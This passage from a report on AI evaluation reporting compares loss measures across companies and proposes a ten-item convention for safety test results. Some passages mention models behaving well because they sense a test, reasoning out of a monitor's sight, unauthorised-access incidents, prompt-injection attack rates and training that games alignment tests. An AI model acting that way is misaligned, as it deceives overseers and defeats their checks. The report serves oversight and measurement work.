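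As evidence, Kaplan published misbehaviour scores from an automated audit of four Claude models that went through the second stage of training in the same period. Lower scores are better, and the models with stronger pretraining did better: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, which may be why it behaved well.

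The audit also supports the argument only weakly, because the models it compared differed in the strength of their pretraining, not in how much reinforcement learning they had. To test the claim directly, Anthropic would have to compare two equally capable models, one with strong pretraining and light reinforcement learning and the other with weak pretraining and heavy reinforcement learning, and see which misbehaved more.

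OpenAI worries about the opposite danger. As loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a human or a monitoring program to read. Kaplan accepts this and notes that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. The reply is that monitors can use the stronger pretrained models too, so they should improve along with the models they watch. That may be true, but a stronger monitor doesn't help much if the model doesn't write down its reasoning.

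### Whose text, and how it is split

Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 and GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports from Kaplan's post that each company uses its own data and units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. The two losses therefore don't show that Anthropic is far ahead, or that its model would break a limit of 0.70 by a wide margin, though a reader could easily conclude either.

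Companies split text into tokens differently, which is part of the problem. In the example above, the model gave "chocolate" a probability of 40%, for a loss of 0.92 on one token. Suppose another company's model splits the word into three tokens and gives them probabilities of 50%, 80% and 100%. These also multiply to 40%, so the two models predict the word equally well. But the second model's loss per token is only 0.31, because the same total of 0.92 is divided over three tokens.

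Davidmanheim (2026) objects in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison of loss per token would put Anthropic's models closer to any fixed limit. Developers could also exploit this effect by switching to longer tokens, which would raise their loss per token without weakening the model.

Dividing by bytes instead of tokens solves this. A byte is a unit of computer storage, and an ordinary English letter takes up one. The number of bytes in a text stays the same however a company splits it:

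loss per byte = loss per token × number of tokens ÷ number of bytes

"Chocolate" has nine letters, so both models have a loss of 0.10 per byte on it. The correction can reverse a ranking. Suppose two companies test their models on the same file of 4,000 bytes.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the file | 1,000 | 1,300 |
| Loss per token | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Total loss | 760 | 806 |
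| Loss per byte | 0.190 | 0.202 |

Company B would break a limit of 0.70 per token and Company A wouldn't, even though A's model predicts the file better.

The same issue can affect comparisons between one company's models. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4 and that OpenAI may not have corrected for this. If the newer method produces fewer, longer tokens, the small fall from 0.91 to 0.904 would understate the improvement.

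Loss per byte can be compared between models only on the same text, and even then a model has an advantage if it trained on similar material. For this reason, Patel and Han compared their models on test questions instead of by loss. Ord also argued that recent models train more heavily on code, which would make them look better on OpenAI's codebase. Ivanov's results are somewhat reassuring. The study corrected for differences in tokens and measured loss on web pages, code and a miscellaneous collection, all more recent than the models' training data. The three sets of results agreed closely, and the choice between them hardly changed the 52%.

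### One yardstick or several

The two companies disagree over loss, but their positions overlap. Pachocki's limits would also use "other measurements", and Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning. Kaplan would add a capability index, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research and how involved humans remain. Others would give loss a smaller role. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, would base limits on how models behave in isolated test environments, because loss can't show what an agent will do with access to real systems. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, plans to watch AI's share of the work of building models and whether monitoring is improving.

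There is more reason to use a common measure for limits than for ordinary reports, because competitors have to trust that everyone is stopping at the same point. With five measures, each company can argue for the ones that make it look furthest from the limit. But loss can't yet provide a common limit, because the two published loss curves are in different units.

The measures also become available at different times. A company can estimate operations before it starts training, and measure loss during and after pretraining. It can calculate a meaningful capability score only after reinforcement learning, when the model may already be useful for building the next one. To address this, Kaplan proposes a waiting period before a company uses a new model for AI research. A regulator that relied on capability scores alone would lose the chance to step in earlier.

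A rule with several measures has to specify what happens when they disagree. Suppose a rule sets a loss limit of 0.88 and a capability limit of 140 for the four OpenAI models. If crossing either limit is enough to require more safety work, the requirement applies to GPT-4.5 because of its loss and to o1 and o3 because of their capability scores, but not to GPT-4o. If a model has to cross both limits, the requirement applies to none of them. A company could then avoid the extra safety work by gaming just one measure, whereas under the either-limit rule, a company that games its loss can still face the requirement because of its capability score.

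The first version would stop some models that turn out to be harmless, and GPT-4.5 might have been one. That drawback is easier to accept if crossing a limit leads to more testing instead of a ban. Someone outside the company would still have to check the figures. Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to admit embedded evaluators. These evaluators could bring their own unpublished text, run each company's pretrained model on it and report the loss per byte.

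## What a reporting standard should require

Companies that agree to a common limit need a common measure, but a company writing a system card can still choose its own. Several organisations have proposed rules for these reports, but they mostly ask companies to describe their tests more fully and let each company choose the unit and denominator.

### What existing standards settle

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A reviewer gives a report one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. The criteria cover only the reporting, so a company can get full marks for a clear description of a bad test.

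STREAM sets some requirements for reporting the denominator. A company has to say how many questions it used and, if it shortened a longer test, how many questions the full test has and how it picked the subset. It also has to report the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty. But the company can choose its own summary statistic, and it only has to justify that choice briefly to get full marks.

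In STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example of good reporting in which a model averages 47.3% on a test and reaches 68.8% in its best run. They expect the average and the maximum to be the most informative figures, and argue that the maximum may matter more in weapons-related tests, because one dangerous answer can be enough. But the maximum tends to rise with the number of times the company runs the test. Scores in the example have a standard deviation of 8.2 points from run to run. If they follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs would average about 60% and the best of 100 about 68%, with no change in the model.

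The example's 95% interval, 42.1% to 52.5%, matches the spread of ten runs (2 × 8.2 ÷ √10 = 5.2 points either side). It shows how far the average might move if the company ran the same questions again, but it doesn't account for the company's choice of questions. On a 48-question test, the size of another STREAM example, accounting for that choice could widen the interval to as much as 14 points either side. Two companies could both follow STREAM and publish intervals that cover different sources of uncertainty.

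Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) argue in *EVALUATION CARDS* that a model name, a test name and a score aren't enough to identify a result. Their public catalogue of test results traces each score through up to five levels, ending with the scoring rule. For instance, it lists a GPT-5 score of 0.994 on "MATH" as accuracy on the advanced part of the MATH-500 version, within a collection of tests from Artificial Analysis. This prevents many mix-ups, since pass@1 and pass@10 on the same test would appear as separate entries. But the word "accuracy" doesn't show whether the testers asked each question once or ten times, and the catalogue accepts records with empty fields.

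Reuel and colleagues made the fields optional because past attempts to get evaluators to fill in forms had little success. They also interviewed 12 people, including policy staff and engineers, partly to learn which missing details stop them from using a result. Ten interviewees discussed how readers can't see the parts of a test from a single score. These interviews show what information readers want, but not whether having it would change their decisions.

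The catalogue's figures suggest that voluntary reporting alone won't fill the gaps. The catalogue covers about 102,000 results, and 96.5% of its combinations of model, test and scoring rule lack at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a test, only one organisation had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the catalogue's 5% threshold about half the time.

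Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety test results, comes closer to specifying the denominator, because it briefly describes the one used in each featured test. Its chemical weapons score is the "chance of a break within one attempt", where a break is a successful attack. Its cheating score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. But the tracker's list of new models omits these descriptions, showing GPT-6.2 Astra's 1.4% for chemical misuse next to its 0.8% for cheating.

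Gray Swan also publishes counts for its November 2026 contest, in which volunteers attacked AI models. Participants achieved 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million attempts (2.8%), with each user message counted as one attempt. Of the 4,508 participants, 1,179 (26%) had at least one break. A reader would probably not guess from the 2.8% alone that a quarter of the participants succeeded, and couldn't tell from the 26% alone that participants sent an average of more than 1,200 messages each.

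In medicine, the CONSORT guideline for reporting randomised trials recommends giving both the absolute and the relative effect when an outcome is yes-or-no, such as survival. A report that a treatment halves the risk of death should therefore also state the risk itself. McCaslin and colleagues cite CONSORT as one of the standards that helped older fields with similar problems.

Governments are also writing guidance. A network of institutes from nine countries and the European Union completed its first best-practice document in July 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's post *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

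### Ten items for each important result

The convention below is this report's proposal, and no standards body has adopted it. Like CONSORT, it sets rules for presenting results but not for choosing what to test. It would apply to any result a company uses to justify a decision about a model. The right-hand column gives an example for the invented office agent, with a cost and decision that are also invented.

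| Item | Entry for the office agent |
|---|---|
| Raw count and denominator | 30 misbehaviours in 1,000 attempts |
| Rates per attempt and per scenario | 3% of attempts, 8% of scenarios |
| Results at fixed attempt counts | 3% with one attempt, 8% within ten, not tested at 100 |
| Failure rate beside the score | 97% acceptable, 3% misbehaviour |
| Absolute change, then relative | From 6% to 3% of attempts: down three percentage points, or half |
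| Interval | 1% to 5% of attempts, treating each scenario as one piece of evidence |
| Excluded cases | None |
| Exposure in use | One million uses a day; nobody knows how many resemble the test |
| Cost per task | $0.40 per job completed without misbehaviour |
| Decision | Whether the agent may send email without a person's approval |

A report should give the raw count first, because readers can check the percentages against it, while a rounded percentage may fit many different counts. The report should also define what the testers counted. For example, the 43% of audit transcripts in which Claude Mythos 5.2 showed evaluation awareness are those that scored 6 or more. According to the system card wording that cheema quotes, a transcript scores 2 to 5 when the evidence is weak, or when the model treats the situation as a test but doesn't act on it. So the other 57% may include many transcripts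 in which the model suspected a test.

The count should also separate serious cases from minor ones. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a guide to designing, running and reporting such tests, includes severity of harm in what a safety test measures. A single total that counts a lunch menu and a payroll file equally omits severity.

With both rates, an overseer can tell whether failures come from a few scenarios or are spread across the test. The rate per attempt should be an average over scenarios, so that running a failure-prone scenario more often doesn't change it.

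Companies should report attack success at the same fixed numbers of attempts, so that readers don't have to compare one company's result within 15 attempts with another's within 100. One, ten and 100 attempts would be reasonable. A company that makes 100 independent attempts at each scenario can use the pass@k formula to calculate the results for one and ten from the same runs. The formula doesn't work for attackers who learn from earlier attempts, because the order of their attempts matters. For those attackers, the company should report the number of scenarios in which an attack had succeeded by the first, tenth and hundredth attempts.

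If an agent works unattended, the report should also state the share of scenarios the agent handled correctly on every attempt. The office agent did this in 92% of scenarios, with ten attempts at each.

Attempting each of 100 scenarios 100 times takes 10,000 runs, which could be too expensive for long tasks. A company that stops at ten attempts per scenario should be able to say so and leave the 100-attempt figure blank. An extrapolated figure would be worse than a blank, because attack success often levels off well below the rate predicted by assuming that attempts are independent.

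A company can add the failure rate with almost no extra work, and it makes differences between scores near 1 easier to see, as with GPT-5.5 and its predecessor. Keeping the score as well helps readers who follow a series.

There is good evidence for reporting both the absolute and the relative change, but putting the absolute change first is more of a guess. Relative reductions tend to sway people even when other figures accompany them, so a busy reader should at least see the smaller-looking number first. The entry also has to state the two levels being compared, not only the difference between them. McCaslin and colleagues warn that comparing each model with other models can have a "ratcheting" effect, in which a series of modest increases hides how dangerous the latest model is in absolute terms.

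For the interval, a company should say what it treated as a separate piece of evidence, which would usually be the scenario. If the test found no failures, the entry should give the upper limit from the rule of three instead of just 0%.

Excluded cases are easy to overlook, even for the company that ran the test. In its first search for unauthorised access, Anthropic missed the batch of transcripts that contained the fourth incident, and it noticed only while assembling transcripts to share with METR. A requirement to report exclusions might not have revealed the gap, because Anthropic didn't know about it. Anthropic found it because it had to share the data, which suggests that outsiders should be able to check exclusions in particular.

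Smaller discrepancies matter too. Gray Swan's summary of its November contest gives the number of models as 24 in one place and 26 in another. There may be a simple reason, such as two models not qualifying for the ranking, and a line about exclusions would explain it.

Companies will have to leave exposure partly blank more often than any other item. Marking it "unknown" is still worthwhile, because readers then know not to multiply a test's failure rate by the number of users. Similarly, Anthropic already asks researchers who apply for its wellbeing grants to explain how simulated users may differ from real ones, and to check their tests against real use where possible. Anthropic and its competitors could do the same in their own system cards.

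The entry should state the cost of the test, because more effort can raise the score. In STREAM's invented example, the model's average rises from 47.3% to 63.7% when the testers add better supporting software, allow longer answers and keep the best of five. STREAM asks companies for limits on time or tokens, but an overseer also needs a price to judge who could afford the higher score. For an attack, the nearest equivalent is the attackers' working time. STREAM's sample text mentions 240 hours of work on general ways around the safeguards and 12 more on one test. Withstanding that much work would be much stronger evidence for a safeguard than withstanding a single afternoon of it.

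### The decision behind the figure

A company that states the decision must also say what result would have changed it. STREAM has a good version of this requirement. It asks which scores would be strong evidence that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether the company chose those scores before running the test. In its example, a score below 60% on a laboratory test counts as strong evidence that the model lacks the ability, because beginners score 60%. A higher score leads to more testing.

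*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that companies usually don't explain why their results indicate safety. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) complains more broadly that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. An example of such a claim is "We will release the agent if it misbehaves in fewer than 5% of scenarios", a condition the office agent would fail because it misbehaved in 8%.

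Naming the decision also reveals tests that don't fit it. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) asks readers to name the capital of Laos, then to choose it from London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Many people who couldn't recall the answer could pick it from the list. Similarly, a model that spots errors planted in a published laboratory protocol may not be able to help someone whose own experiment has failed. If the decision depends on whether a model can help beginners in a laboratory, a score for spotting planted errors is only indirect evidence, however carefully the company reports it.

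Anthropic openly says that when it calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on tests that somebody built. Readers of a system card would benefit from seeing this explanation next to the claim.

### One published result, rewritten

Anthropic's browser test of Claude Opus 4.8 is a fair trial for the convention, because the company published rates per attempt and per scenario. The result that most readers would remember is the 0.5% of attempts that succeeded with safeguards on. In the proposed form, it would read:

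> Attackers had ten tries at Claude Opus 4.8, with safeguards and extended thinking, in each of 129 web scenarios. They succeeded at least once in five scenarios (3.9%; 95% interval 2% to 9%, with the scenario as the unit). Six or seven of about 1,290 single tries succeeded (0.5%), and the model resisted the other 99.5%. Nobody tested 100 tries per scenario. Against Opus 4.7, the same attacks succeeded at least once in 16 scenarios (12.4%), so the rate fell by 8.5 percentage points, or 69%. The red-teamers had developed the attacks against Opus 4.7. The totals leave out attacks that the model never viewed. How often users meet such attacks is unknown, and Anthropic would have to supply the attackers' working time. These figures are for deciding whether customers should let the agent browse with these safeguards on.

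The entry says "six or seven" because the rounded 0.5% fits either number. Anthropic could settle that in a moment.

Leading with the rate per scenario makes the result look worse, and the progress smaller, than leading with the rate per attempt, which fell by 88%, from 4.2% to 0.5%. The scenario rate still seems the better lead for this decision because an attacker who can plant one malicious page can usually plant ten. For a product that blocks an attacker after one try, the rate per attempt should come first. The convention requires a company to report both rates, but someone still has to judge which one suits the decision.

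Chance is unlikely to explain the improvement. Even if the five scenarios and the 16 had none in common, two equally robust models would produce a split that uneven only about 3% of the time. A bigger concern is that the attacks may have suited the older model, which no interval would account for. The sentence about how the red-teamers developed the attacks may therefore be the most important in the entry.

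The rates without safeguards, 31.5% of attempts and 62.8% of scenarios, would need a second entry, because a company planning to build its own browser agent on Anthropic's API would use them for a different decision.

### Length

Evaluation reports are already too long for most of the people who have to act on them, and a standard that required ten more items for every number would make this worse. In Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, the section on one threat, a misaligned model in a high-stakes setting, runs from page 17 to at least page 83, according to the table of contents.

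The rewritten entry is about 120 words, roughly a quarter of a page. Thirty such entries would add about eight pages to a 200-page system card, and they could replace some of the existing text. The remaining results could go in a data file that lists the successes and attempts for each scenario, so an outside analyst could recalculate nearly everything. Many board members probably skip the 200 pages already, but they could read the thirty entries if those came first.

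Companies might still object to the work involved. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers to their own criteria and found that a few sentences were often enough. Reuel and colleagues are more pessimistic about forms and prefer to extract the information automatically. Both approaches are useful here, because software can calculate the first six items from a test log, but someone who knows the product has to report the exclusions, exposure, cost and decision.

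### Gaming

A company can fill in every item truthfully and still mislead readers, and no rule about presentation can prevent this. Suppose the office company adds 100 harmless scenarios to its test. The agent now misbehaves in 30 of 2,000 attempts and eight of 200 scenarios, so its rates halve to 1.5% and 4% although the agent hasn't changed.

A company that changes a test could report the old scenarios separately for at least one more release, which would expose the trick above. It could also register the scenarios, attempt counts and thresholds with an outside body before it runs the test. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they don't end up in training data, which protects against a different problem. Cotra notes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to do well on alignment tests, and a model trained that way would get excellent results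 in any reporting format.

Another risk is box-ticking, which McCaslin and colleagues tried to avoid by asking concrete questions, such as whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key, rather than how the company developed the test. They also had five people score two real reports with a draft of STREAM, then clarified the criteria. Anyone who adopts the convention here should test it the same way, especially the term "excluded cases", which two reviewers could easily interpret differently.

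### Business secrets

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Most of the ten items shouldn't raise this problem. For example, a competitor would learn very little about a company's business from the number of times the company attacked its own model in a test.

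Exposure and cost are more sensitive, since they could reveal how many customers use a product or how much computing it needs. A company could give a range, such as "between 100,000 and one million uses a day", which would be enough to judge the scale of a problem. Companies sometimes volunteer more than this objection suggests. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company divides its computing between uses.

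If a figure has to stay secret, STREAM lets the company give it to an independent body and publish that body's statement about it. Readers then need to know how much freedom that body had. The METR staff Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) set a good example in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by stating that they worked only from Anthropic's internal report, that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, and that it redacted nothing. Readers can take these details into account, which they couldn't do if told only that the section was "independently reviewed".

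### Different risks

STREAM's criteria are for question-and-answer tests about chemical and biological weapons. McCaslin and colleagues think many would also apply to other subjects, such as hacking, but warn that the criteria aren't enough for reporting red-teaming or experiments on people. The ten items have similar limits.

Uplift studies measure how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with ordinary tools such as web search. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on a draft about evaluations of this kind. Suppose two of 50 beginners complete a laboratory task without the model, and six of another 50 complete it with the model. The denominator is people, and "results at fixed attempt counts" makes little sense if each person tries once, but other items in the standard are still useful. Success rose from 4% to 12%, which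 is eight percentage points or a threefold increase, and a difference that size could easily be luck with so few people. A headline that said only "triples success" would leave out both the eight-point difference and the possibility that it was luck.

The convention suits a single serious incident even less. When a model breaks into a real company's computers, the overseer mainly needs an account of what happened, what the model had permission to do and why nobody stopped it. The report can give a rate per million transcripts at the end.

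A standard could reasonably require five items for any test result: the count with its denominator, the failure rate, the interval, the exclusions and the decision. A company could mark any of the other five as not applicable if it gave a reason. STREAM already does this for comparisons with human experts. A company that leaves them out has to explain why, for instance because recruiting the experts would be illegal or because models passed human level on that test long ago. A regulator could then reject a poor reason, which it can't do when a report leaves out a figure without comment.
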